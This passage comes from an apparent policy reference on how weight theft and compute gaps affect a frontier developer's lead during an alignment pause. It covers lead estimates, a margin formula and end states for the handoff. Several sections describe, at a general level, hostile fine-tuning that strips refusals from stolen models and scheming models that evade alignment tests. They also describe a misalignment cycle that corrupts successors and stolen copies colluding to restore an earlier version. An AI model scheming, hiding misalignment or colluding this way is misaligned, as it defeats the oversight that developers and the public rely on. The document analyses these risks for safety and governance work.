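For a month of research to achieve more than this, the methods have to work on the leader's strongest models and keep working after further training. The agents have to learn when to abandon an approach. Developers also need tests for faults that are rare, new or easy for a model to hide. Chen and colleagues suggest AI that predicts which failures the next model will have, and tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. AI reviewers could reduce the human checkers' workload, but someone first has to test whether they can tell good research from bad.

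A leader can do most of this before it pauses, and can test whether it worked. It could give its agents the questions from its own unpublished projects, as Kirgis and colleagues did, and have the researchers who know the answers grade the results. If the agents still fail, the pause will mostly speed up repairs to faults the leader already knows about.

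## How much of the lead is left once a rival has the same model?

How many months a leader can spend on alignment research depends on how far behind its rival is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, those projects pull ahead. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

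Amodei's rule is exact only if the rival has no copy of the leader's model and advances at the leader's speed. The leader's margin shrinks if the rival steals the model and grows if a shortage of chips slows the rival down. A leader that counts only one of these effects can misjudge its margin by many months.

### What a thief gets, and what it still lacks

A rival that steals the model gets every capability the model had when it was copied. The rival can run as many copies as its chips allow, train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and read the reasoning that the leader hides from its customers. It can also use the copies for AI research.

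A rival that steals the model's weights does not get the leader's chips. It also may not get the serving software, which divides a large model among many chips and keeps them all busy. The leader writes this software for its own hardware, so a rival with different chips has to rewrite it. The rival also lacks the code, data and practice tasks that the leader used in training, and the staff who know which approaches failed. It does not get later versions of the model unless it steals again.

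The copy can help with some of these shortages, though it can't give the rival more chips. A model that programs well can write much of the serving software and invent practice tasks. The rival can also buy some of what is missing. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, leading developers pay a premium for new data sets and training tasks, which sellers often offer more widely and far more cheaply some months later. Moving large files is a nuisance at most. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. A model's weights take up far less space.

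Until models could do research, what a rival still lacked after stealing one protected the leader fairly well. A rival that stole a model able to write good prose and simple programs could have sold access to it and trained on its text. To build the next model, the rival would still have had to learn how the leader built this one, and the time that takes makes up much of a head start. A stolen model that can do AI R&D lets the rival skip much of that learning, because the model can do work the rival lacks the people to do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without assembling a skilled research workforce, and that leaked systems can keep improving after the leak.

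Clymer and colleagues also propose that this danger begins when AI automates most of a developer's research and engineering, meaning that going without AI would reduce the developer's productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. They set a further threshold, which AI may never cross, for agents that can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities (for instance, within a year) with little computing power and help from a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. They count anything under 100 times what frontier developers use for training as little computing power, so a model could cross this threshold and still be of limited use to a thief with few chips.

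The models that Kirgis and colleagues tested in mid-2026 could do the engineering for a research project but chose their experiments badly. A rival that stole one of them would have needed fewer engineers but still needed researchers with good judgement. China has many such researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, according to 80,000 Hours, and more and more of them stay. A small state or a criminal group would have more trouble finding researchers with good judgement.

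### From head start to margin

A simple formula shows how theft and a shortage of chips combine. The formula and its inputs are this reference's own illustration and not a published model. It has five inputs:

- *H* is the head start in months.
- *s* is the set-up time, the months between the theft and the day the rival has the copy doing useful research.
- *D* is the distance, the months the leader needs at full speed to get from its present model to the next dangerous level of capability.
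- *c* is the rival's compute as a fraction of the leader's.
- *a* is a number that expresses how strongly research speed depends on compute. Doubling the compute makes research 2^*a* times as fast.

A rival with a fraction *c* of the compute works at *c*^*a* times the leader's speed, so it needs *D* × *c*^(−*a*) months to cover the distance that the leader covers in *D*. Without theft, it first spends *H* months catching up and arrives after *H* + *D* × *c*^(−*a*) months. The leader arrives after its pause plus *D* months. The margin is the pause at which the two arrive together:

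Margin without theft = *H* + *D* × (*c*^(−*a*) − 1)

A rival with a stolen copy spends *s* months on setting it up, where it would otherwise have spent *H* months catching up:

Margin with theft = *s* + *D* × (*c*^(−*a*) − 1)

The difference is *H* − *s*. Theft removes the head start, apart from the set-up time, and leaves the compute advantage as it was.

Suppose *H* is 7 months, *s* is 1 month, *D* is 2 months, *c* is 1/4 and *a* is 0.5. Four to the power of 0.5 is 2, so the rival works at half the leader's speed and needs four months to do the leader's two months of work. Without theft, the rival arrives after 7 + 4 = 11 months, and the leader can pause for nine months. With theft, the rival arrives after 1 + 4 = 5 months, and the leader can pause for three months.

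| Change to the example | Margin without theft (months) | Margin with theft (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 |
| The rival has as much compute as the leader (*c* = 1) | 7 | 1 |
| The next dangerous level is further off (*D* = 6) | 13 | 7 |
| The next dangerous level is very close (*D* = 0.5) | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| The theft took place two months before the pause | 9 | 1 |

With equal compute, theft leaves the leader only the month that the rival needs to get the copy working.

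The earlier-theft case assumes that the leader finished its present model two months before the pause and spent those months testing it, while the rival was already working on its copy. If the leader spent them improving the model instead, the rival has an older version and must make four months' worth of the leader's progress. At half the leader's speed, that takes eight months, after a month of set-up. The rival then arrives seven months into the pause, and the margin is five months. A leader therefore needs to know both which version the rival has and when the rival took it.

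The time a leader gains from a compute advantage is proportional to the distance *D*. With four times the rival's chips, the leader gains six months if the next dangerous level is six months away, but only about two weeks if it is two weeks away. Faster AI progress shortens *D*, so this gain could shrink to almost nothing even if the ratio of chips stays the same. Set-up time may also shrink as models get better at writing the software that the thief is missing.

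The formula overstates the margin if safety measures slow the leader down after the pause, because a rival that skips those measures would not be slowed. With an alignment tax of 25%, the leader would need 2.5 months for the last stretch, and the margin after theft would fall from 3 months to 2.5.

### How far behind are rivals?

Several groups have estimated how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models, so the gap is a rough guide to the lead over a Chinese rival. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average gap at four months for January to May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. This method favours the open models, because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher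 than the closed one, the gap is six months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap is 4 months on brief tasks that each test a particular skill, and 7 months on simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model has to plan and carry out many steps, which is closer to what AI research demands. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from either figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for hacking, from October 2026, of 6 to 7 months.

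These estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, included non-public tests and found it about eight months behind. Results for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also vary by test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, counts 19 wins out of 35 against GPT-5.6 Sol on the tests that Kimi K3's developer published. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that in a simulated 32-step network attack, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

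Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese model scored only 3% below its American competitors on LiveBench, a public benchmark. It is hard to convert this gap into a lead in months, because a small difference can take many months to close if scores bunch together near the top of a test.

All of these comparisons use released models, and the leader's best model may not be among them. ChinaTalk takes seven months as the average gap between Chinese and American models and adds two, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the most the gap could reach as export controls and the crackdown on copying take effect. The worked example's seven months is therefore reasonable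 for a Chinese rival and may be low. American competitors may be much closer. With equal compute and the three-month head start that Kokotajlo's audience expected, theft would cut the margin from three months to one.

The published gaps measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the rival's current one, whereas the head start is the time the rival still needs to match the leader's current model. The two are equal only if the rival keeps trailing by the same amount of time, and following may get harder during a pause.

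Chinese developers have followed partly by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" because rivals also pick up proven techniques, cheaper data and gossip, much as cyclists save effort by riding close behind someone else. Rivals can follow quite fast. Epoch AI recounts that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

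The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the *23 low-regret recommendations*, estimates that distillation cuts the American lead over Chinese developers by about 6.5 months. According to ChinaTalk's account of its reasoning, the leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Evidence for the 6.5-month figure is scarce, but another calculation supports the 13-month figure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. Despite the title, its author expects a fall of perhaps 20-fold over the next year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model after about 11 months.

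If the leader keeps its best model private during the pause, a rival without a copy cannot distil it, and the head start could grow from about seven months towards thirteen. Better defences against distillation would have the same effect. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic believes its safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

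Blocking distillation doesn't slow down a rival that steals the weights, because it can query its own copy as often as it likes and read the full reasoning. In the worked example, extending the head start from 7 months to 13 increases the margin from 9 months to 15 if there is no theft. If the weights are stolen, the margin is 3 months with either head start. The better the leader blocks distillation, the more a rival gains by stealing the weights. Export controls on chips also lengthen the head start, which theft removes, but they continue to slow the rival's progress after it has the copy.

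### What the extra chips are worth

The ratio of 16 to 1 compares groups of companies, while *c* compares the leader with whoever holds the copy. If the leader and a single Chinese company each have a similar share of their own country's compute, the Chinese company might have about a sixteenth of the leader's. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the US–China agreement in *AI 2040*, puts the US and Chinese shares of world compute before the agreement at 80% and 8%, a ratio of 10 to 1.

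But a government could pool the chips of many companies behind one project. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It separately estimates that OpenAI was using about 10 to 15% at that time. A project with every Chinese-owned chip would therefore have had between a third and a half of OpenAI's compute. This is an extreme case, since the government would have to take chips away from the country's chatbots and cloud services. The AI Futures Project has considered a scenario in which China centralises almost all its compute by 2027 while the United States barely centralises at all, and it still finds America ahead.

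An American rival is a harder case, because the company with the best model may not have the most chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, whereas Google DeepMind belongs to a company that owns an enormous number of chips. If a rival with that much hardware held a copy of the model, *c* could be 1 or more, and the leader would have no compute advantage.

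Estimates of *a* are harder to find. Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Ten to the power of 0.7 is about 5, so *a* would be about 0.7, which is better for the leader than the 0.5 in the worked example. The table uses both values, with a set-up time of one month and a distance of two months.

| Who holds the copy | *c* | Margin with theft, *a* = 0.5 (months) | Margin with theft, *a* = 0.7 (months) |
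|---|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company, at the 16-to-1 ratio | 1/16 | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| A Chinese project, at Forethought's ratio | 1/10 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| A project with all Chinese-owned chips, against OpenAI alone | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| An American rival with as many chips as the leader | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If a leader believes it faces one Chinese company but its rival is a project with all of China's chips, it would overestimate its margin by roughly five to ten months. Who holds the copy and how much compute they can gather can therefore matter as much as whether the model was stolen.

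Automation probably raises *a*. Research speed depends on how much thinking the researchers do and on how many experiments they can run. A common way of writing such a relationship is

Research speed = (research labour)^α × (compute for experiments)^β

where α and β are numbers, usually below 1, that express how much each input contributes. While people do the thinking, a rival with a quarter of the chips can still employ as many researchers as the leader, so only its experiments suffer, and *a* equals β. Once AI does the thinking, labour runs on chips as well, and *a* becomes α + β. If α were 0.3 and β were 0.4, automation would raise *a* from 0.4 to 0.7. A rival with a quarter of the leader's compute would then go from 57% of the leader's speed to 38%. So the same change that makes a stolen copy so useful also makes a shortage of chips a bigger handicap.

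However, the handicap may not last long. Forethought works out what would happen if the agreement in *AI 2040* collapsed in 2033, when the world would have about 100 times as much compute as when the agreement began. An intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If *a* is 0.7, having ten times the rival's compute gives the leader two years when *D* is six months, but only two months when *D* is half a month.

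How much chips matter also depends on what the next step requires. If it requires one very large training run using known methods, training time is almost inversely proportional to compute, and *a* is close to 1. A rival with a sixteenth of the leader's chips would need 32 months for a run that took the leader two. If the next step is a better algorithm that works on existing hardware, the rival may need far less time. Researchers describe this trade-off using effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. A rival with a quarter of the leader's chips could match the leader's effective compute by finding a fourfold efficiency improvement that the leader did not have. But the rival has no special advantage in finding one, since it can run fewer experiments.

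A leader can affect how much of its lead is left to some extent. In discussing secret projects that break an international agreement, Forethought suggests favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing hardware and software for each other so that stolen software runs badly on other hardware. The first measure would raise *a*, and the second would lengthen the set-up time and make the rival's chips less effective. The leader would have to take both measures before the theft.

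### Would the rival race?

The formula assumes that the rival immediately uses its copy to work on the next model. A rival short of chips may be unable to do this on a useful scale, because it needs compute both to run thousands of AI researchers and to carry out their experiments. China's chip shortage is unlikely to end soon. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

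For espionage, an intelligence agency could have the model attempt thousands of network attacks with a tiny fraction of the compute that AI research needs. In AISI's tests, an attempt at a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at the developer's public prices.

The agency would also gain hacking skill that its own country's developers may not have. When UK AISI and CAISI asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks, the best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither result shows how the models would do against a well-protected target. But an agency that had stolen a model for its hacking skill would have good reason to use it for hacking and to keep it from commercial developers,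 any of whom might give the theft away. The leader could then keep most of its lead in AI development, at least until the agency used the copy to break in again and steal a newer version.

A rival might also hold back to keep the theft secret. If it sold access to the copy, someone might recognise the model. It might also be unable to use all its compute. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027, and describes renting chips abroad as the biggest channel for getting it. Tencent, for example, has a deal to rent from the American company Oracle. Running a stolen American model on an American company's servers would seriously risk exposing the theft. If secrecy kept the rival from using half its compute in the worked example, *c* would fall from 1/4 to 1/8, and the margin after theft would rise from 3 months to about 4.7.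 A small team working under strict secrecy would probably also take longer than a month to set up the copy.

The rival can still race in secret, though. It can train the next model on its own chips, release nothing, and later present the result as its own work. How likely this is depends partly on how much the rival wants to reach the next level first, which outsiders tend to judge badly. Qian argues that many American claims about China's progress mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. A stolen model is also a resource, and it may not lead to a better model without enough chips and people who can use it well.

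Even so, a leader cannot conclude much from a rival's restraint before the pause. In the worked example, the rival needs five months to reach the next dangerous level, and a leader that keeps going needs two. The rival has no prospect of getting there first, so it may as well use its copy of the model for espionage. Announcing a five-month pause gives the rival a reason to race, because the leader will then take seven months and the rival can get there two months earlier.

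## Does the leader's alignment work protect anyone from the rival's copy?

A pause can't change a copy that a rival has already taken. The leader's alignment work can reduce the danger from that copy only if the rival adopts the results, if governments act on them, or if the leader ends up with trustworthy AI that is strong enough to deal with the rival.

### What the copy inherits

Developers make a model safe partly by training it and partly by surrounding it with other software. Training changes the weights, so a thief gets its effects, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The surrounding software, which blocks harmful requests and monitors for misuse, runs separately, so a thief who has only the weights doesn't get it. When CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models, it switched off the American models' outside safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to see what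 the models could do. A rival with the weights could run the model without those safeguards, much as CAISI's testers did.

The rival can also remove much of the alignment work that its copy does inherit. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on models that anyone can download. The evidence also applies to stolen models, because the developer can't control who retrains them either. They find that dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning (brief further training that adjusts the weights once per step) can undo the best ordinary safety training. Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile examples, but when other researchers attack those models, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens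 of dollars. Retraining a frontier model would cost more than retraining most of the models in these studies, but a rival that can afford to run one can also afford to retrain it.

OpenAI gave its open model gpt-oss extensive safety training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company then got the model to refuse almost no unsafe requests without lowering its scores on general tests.

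Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it. Casper and colleagues think this protection lasts longer when the filter removes a whole scientific field, but it does little to protect simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on even the better results. In one of its experiments, a model with this kind of protection took 150 updates to learn the unwanted material, and a model without it took 125. Rewriting the unprotected model in a different numerical form raised its figure to 225, while rewriting the protected one lowered its figure to 125. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore come from the numerical form. Filtering also can't address the danger that matters most here, because a leader that wants help with alignment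 research needs a model that is good at AI research.

A rival may also destroy safety behaviour by accident. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that training several safety-trained models on 60,000 further samples of educational material raised the success rate of jailbreak attempts from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 samples from the original safety training brought the rate back to about 2%. A rival that trains its copy to be better at programming could lose the safeguards in the same way. It could prevent this with a small amount of the leader's safety data, if it had that data and wanted to use it.

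Other tendencies last longer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual practice data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The model beat a comparison model on 44 of 53 separate alignment tests. When the researchers then trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the first kept more of its good behaviour in other areas. They don't yet know why. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that after developers had finished shaping their models' behaviour, further training on multiple-choice questions and Python programs left the models about as aligned or misaligned as before.

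So a copy may keep some of its general character after it has lost its refusals, which helps only if that character was good. A rival has every reason to remove the refusals, but it wants a model that obeys it and would gladly keep the model's honesty. It may fail to remove the refusals without also damaging the honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model to write insecure code also made it deceptive and willing to sabotage safety research. If the stolen version was already scheming, this persistence would be bad for everyone, because ordinary further training might leave the scheming in place.

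The leader can't correct any of this remotely. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, whose existing copies no one can recall. The leader can't recall a stolen copy either.

### Would the rival use what the leader learns?

If the leader publishes its alignment methods, a rival running the same weights is unusually well placed to use them. Alignment methods often fail to carry over from one model to another, as Anthropic found when it tried its agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, but an identical copy avoids this problem. Claude Sonnet 5 found training examples that made an early version of Opus 4.8 more honest. If the leader finds such examples for its own model, they should have much the same effect on the rival's copy. The leader doesn't need to know that anyone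 stole the model, and the rival can use the examples without admitting to the theft.

This advantage fades as the rival trains its copy further. After a few months the two sides have different models, and the rival would have to test the leader's methods again before relying on them.

The rival also has to accept the alignment tax, which is tiny for some methods. The 3,000 safety samples that restored jailbreak resistance added 5% to the further training, and Jagadeesh and colleagues added no computing time because they replaced other data with their own. Other precautions cause delays however good the research gets. If people have to approve important steps, the AI must wait for them. If safety depends on strong evidence about each new model, the developer has to delay the next one until it has that evidence.

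The worked example from the previous section shows why a rival might refuse to adopt the leader's alignment methods. The rival reaches the next dangerous level five months after the theft, including a month to set up the copy. Suppose the leader pauses for three and a half months and then takes two and a half months to reach that level, including a 25% alignment tax. It arrives after six months, a month behind the rival. If the rival adopts the leader's methods and incurs the same tax, its four months of work become five, so the two arrive together and the rival loses its lead.

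A rival that expects its AI to turn on it might still give up that month, but it would not if it thought the danger was exaggerated or expected its competitor to cheat. The essay *alignment is not all you need* makes this point about developers in general, arguing that under pressure to be first, they may fail to apply a solution properly even when they have one.

The rival could also adopt only the parts it likes. In one of Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiments, which used only conversations about health, the model's score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from about 14% to 40%. Any developer would want that improvement, because an agent that admits failure is more useful than one that fakes success. The roadmap warns that work on getting better safety research out of AI may also improve its other abilities and speed up AI progress, especially if developers publish it.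 A rival could use a method for training more reliable research agents to build its next model faster, and leave out the monitoring that the leader published with that method.

Kokotajlo's Plan A avoids part of this problem by making everyone publish. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal under which the United States and China would open up their frontier training centres, including their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. The deal would also forbid a rapid intelligence explosion. If a leader publishes alone, no such deal limits what others do with its work. The leader could reduce the risk by releasing safety data and tests while withholding methods that mainly raise performance, though the two are often hard to separate.

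Alignment methods make an AI do what its developer intends, so a hostile government that intends harm could still use its copy to cause it, even after fully adopting the leader's methods. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the first very powerful AIs will probably take orders from the people in charge of them, and that once several groups have AI that can improve itself, the most vicious group may order an attack first. A published solution could make the rival's copy a more dependable weapon by preventing the rival from losing control of it.

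### If the leader finds that the model schemes

Alignment research can also reveal problems in the version of the model that was stolen, and those findings bear on the rival's copy. If the model was scheming before the theft, the rival has a scheming model too, unless the rival's own training happened to change that.

The rival has an obvious interest in knowing this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned AI that does a company's research influences the training of its successor, so that the successor is both misaligned and more capable. A rival that stole a schemer to gain power, and used it to build its next model, could start this cycle in its own data centres and might end up losing power to the stolen model.

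If the leader warns that the model is scheming, a rival that holds the same weights can check. Once the leader publishes its test, the rival can run it on its own copy and should see the same result. Rivals normally have good reason to distrust such a warning, since a leader that wants competitors to slow down would give it whether or not it was true. An outside government can't run the test unless the leader gives it access to the model. Publishing the test is risky, though. The rival may train its copy until the test finds nothing, which could teach the copy to hide its scheming better, and future models may read about the test.

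Convincing evidence of misalignment would be hard to find. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in commercial use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as Hacker-Opus. A leader could easily spend its pause studying a scheming model, find nothing, and so have no warning to give.

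In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky describes the sort of finding that might be persuasive. In his example, developers train a misbehaving system until it appears extremely well behaved. Researchers then examine its internal workings and discover that it checks every situation for a chance to misbehave secretly or decisively. He thinks a single demonstration this convincing could greatly strengthen the case for safety standards and for monitoring whether developers keep to them.

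Theft would also make a scheming model more dangerous to the leader. The roadmap ranks a model's escape from the leading company below threats such as a model secretly tampering with its successor, because most of the computing power is inside the company. An escaped model would usually need to take over another AI project or collude with one. After a theft, the rival's project would already be running copies that probably have the same aims. Even if the leader retrains its own copies, the rival's copies could still try to help the old version regain influence.

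### The four end states in the roadmap

If the pause succeeds, the leader hands over to AI systems that it trusts, which must then prevent anyone from building misaligned superintelligence. The roadmap sketches four ways this could end well. All of them get harder if a rival has an equally capable model, some much more than others.

The systems could solve alignment in a way that keeps working as AI becomes more capable, and give the solution away. Competitors would use it if it added little enough time and expense, leaving many aligned AIs under different owners. This outcome depends least on the leader staying ahead. A stolen copy even makes it easier to hand over the solution at first, for the reasons given above. But the solution has to reach the rival before it builds the next model, and has to be practical for a developer in a close race, which may tolerate only weeks of delay. In his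 playbook, Karnofsky describes a scalable technique that adds little time or expense as the big win in alignment research, and considers it unlikely to be imminent.

If the tax stays high, the roadmap expects competitors that are racing hard to ignore the solution, and thinks their AI would then very probably go rogue. The leader's systems could try to outrun everyone while paying a tax that the others avoid. Suppose both sides start from the same model on the same day. By the formula in the previous section, the rival takes *c*^(−*a*) times as long as the leader would without a tax, so the leader stays ahead only if

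alignment tax < *c*^(−*a*) − 1

With *a* at 0.5, a leader with 16 times the rival's compute can bear a tax of up to 300%. The limit is about 58% against a project with 0.4 times the leader's compute, and zero against an American rival with as many chips as the leader. Each month the rival works on its copy during the pause lowers these limits.

Compute matters even after the rival has the weights, because running a model costs money. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if most of a model's ability comes from computing for longer on each task, a thief still has to pay for that computing. At large scale, running the stolen model would cost much more than training it. A thief short of chips could then run only a few copies at full strength. The roadmap adds that a lead in software may not be decisive, because the competition could move on to new kinds of manufacturing,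 where progress might also be very fast. A state with a strong industrial base could narrow the gap there.

Regulation could stop competitors without a race. The roadmap mentions a law that bars everyone but the leader from building AI, and an arrangement under which everyone uses the expensive alignment methods. The second removes the main reason to refuse those methods, since no one falls behind by using them if everyone else does too. Regulation should reach a domestic rival with a stolen model fairly easily, because the theft is a crime and the government can inspect the rival's data centres, but a foreign state would have to agree to the rules or yield to pressure.

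Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt to dangerous advances in AI that would preserve access to current, safe uses. Such a halt would limit the damage from theft, since both sides would stop with the same model and the rival would lose its chance to build a better one. The rival could still use its copy for espionage, however. Enforcing the agreement would also require detecting research on hidden chips. The roadmap suggests a practical way for the pause to help, by producing AI systems that could inspect a data centre for violations and report only whether it complied. This might make inspections acceptable to a government that wants to protect its secrets.

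The remaining end state is sabotage, by hacking competitors' projects or planting hidden loyalties in their AI. At the extreme, the leading company takes over the world, and few people outside the company would consider that protection. To sabotage a rival, the leader must know where the rival's projects are, be able to disable them, and be confident that the rival won't retaliate with something worse. If the theft is hidden, the leader may not know which project to stop. An equally capable copy makes the other two conditions harder to meet, because the rival can use it to defend its own systems and attack the leader's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A rival with the leader's exact weights has a much better model to practise on, and may already know how to mislead the AI that the leader would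 send against it.

### Does Greenblatt's month survive the theft?

Greenblatt thinks these end states may need surprisingly little time. He tentatively puts the chance above 90% that AI systems well prepared for the handoff would manage the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month. This is one person's guess, and it depends on a lot going right beforehand.

The systems must not be schemers. Greenblatt sets this problem aside, though he considers it a large part of the difficulty. The systems must also do good work on confusing questions where nobody can readily check the answer, including how to align their successors and when to advance capability. In the discussion *ai 2040 plan a*, one of the scenario's authors agrees that making AIs this competent at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Plan A would at least give many people years to work on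 it.

His estimate also relies on what he calls a basin of good deference, a state in which an AI is aligned and wise enough to make its successors more so, with each generation correcting some of the faults of the last. He is fairly confident that something like this exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. If the first systems fall short of it, their successors could get worse, much as in the cycle Pistillo and colleagues describe.

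Current practice makes a well-prepared handoff to AI look doubtful. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI work each week, that people read about 50 of them, and that people see at most about 0.0001% of what the agents do. They expect competition to push companies into handing over one decision after another until no person is involved. A company could then reach the handoff without ever deciding that its AI was ready.

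Even if the conditions hold, the month may not be enough extra time, compared with a reckless project, for the systems to keep each new generation safe. Greenblatt thinks the effort this takes could be negligible or as much as ten times the effort spent on capability. In the worked example, the leader needs two months of full-speed work after the pause, so an extra month allows for safety effort equal to 50% of the capability effort. Ten times the capability effort would take 20 extra months, which the leader wouldn't have even without a theft.

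After the theft, the leader's margin in the example is three months. If it pauses for two, its systems get their month, but if it pauses for all three, they get no extra time and have to match the rival's speed from the first day. When the rival has as many chips as the leader, the margin is one month, so the systems get that month only if the leader doesn't pause to prepare them. Against a single Chinese company with a sixteenth of the leader's chips, the margin is about seven months, so the leader can pause for six and still leave one. The leader can therefore still give its systems Greenblatt's month after a theft, but if it doesn't know about the theft, it may use up that month by accident. In the example, such a leader would believe it had nine months, pause for eight to leave one, and resume three months after the rival had reached the next dangerous level.

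Greenblatt's partial answer is that the AI systems can gain time as they go. They could negotiate with the other side, lobby for regulation, spread better alignment methods, or sabotage foreign projects. He would accept a handoff with too little lead if the systems gained enough time each month to reach the next. An equally capable rival makes this less likely to work, because it can slow the leader down by the same means and can run its copy to try to predict how the leader's systems will bargain. The rival might still want a deal, particularly if it has begun to doubt its own AI.

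### Karnofsky's hope for safety in numbers

Karnofsky hopes that safe developers will join forces until they outnumber the unsafe ones and can slow or stop them, so the leader doesn't have to win outright. Aligned AI would help by improving standards, monitoring and alignment methods, and a small lead for cautious developers could then grow into a large one. He counts developers as safe even if they were just lucky or found alignment easy, so a careless rival that happened to use a good published method would also count as safe.

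Theft matters less here than in a race between two companies, because the rival still has only its own chips. A leader with four times as many can run four copies of the model for each of the rival's, and other cautious companies can add theirs. But only aligned copies count for Karnofsky's purpose. Until the pause produces a reliable alignment method, the leader is running the same possibly misaligned model as the rival, and more copies don't make anyone safer.

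A fourfold advantage in numbers also isn't enough if it takes ten aligned copies to stop the damage that one hostile copy can do. Designing a new disease, for instance, might be much easier than protecting everyone from it. Karnofsky accepts that attack could be this much easier than defence, but doesn't think people should assume so. Greenblatt warns that, for this reason, staying slightly ahead may not be enough.

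Karnofsky argues for information security on the same grounds. He doesn't think a determined state will always get the weights, and argues that imperfect measures could make each attempt take months and often fail. Standards could provide for retaliation against attempted theft, which would matter more if good security made it hard to steal a model without getting caught. He also expects a thief to need much of the surrounding software and working practice, as the previous section described. Security is his only proposal that preserves the leader's advantage over the rival, and the leader has to put it in place before the pause, because later improvements can't undo a theft. Karnofsky discloses that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This bears much more on his support for careful AI companies than on his argument for security.

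### What keeps its value if the rival gets ahead

Results that other people can use keep more of their value than results that only help the leader stay ahead. The table applies this to the main products of a pause.

| What the leader has produced | Its value once the rival is ahead |
|---|---|
| Cheap alignment methods and safety data | High, if the leader publishes them in time and the rival wants an AI it can control |
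| Expensive alignment methods | Low without regulation, because a racing rival will refuse the tax |
| Evidence that the stolen version schemes | High while the rival still depends on that version, since the rival can check it |
| Tools for verifying an agreement | High, though governments still have to agree |
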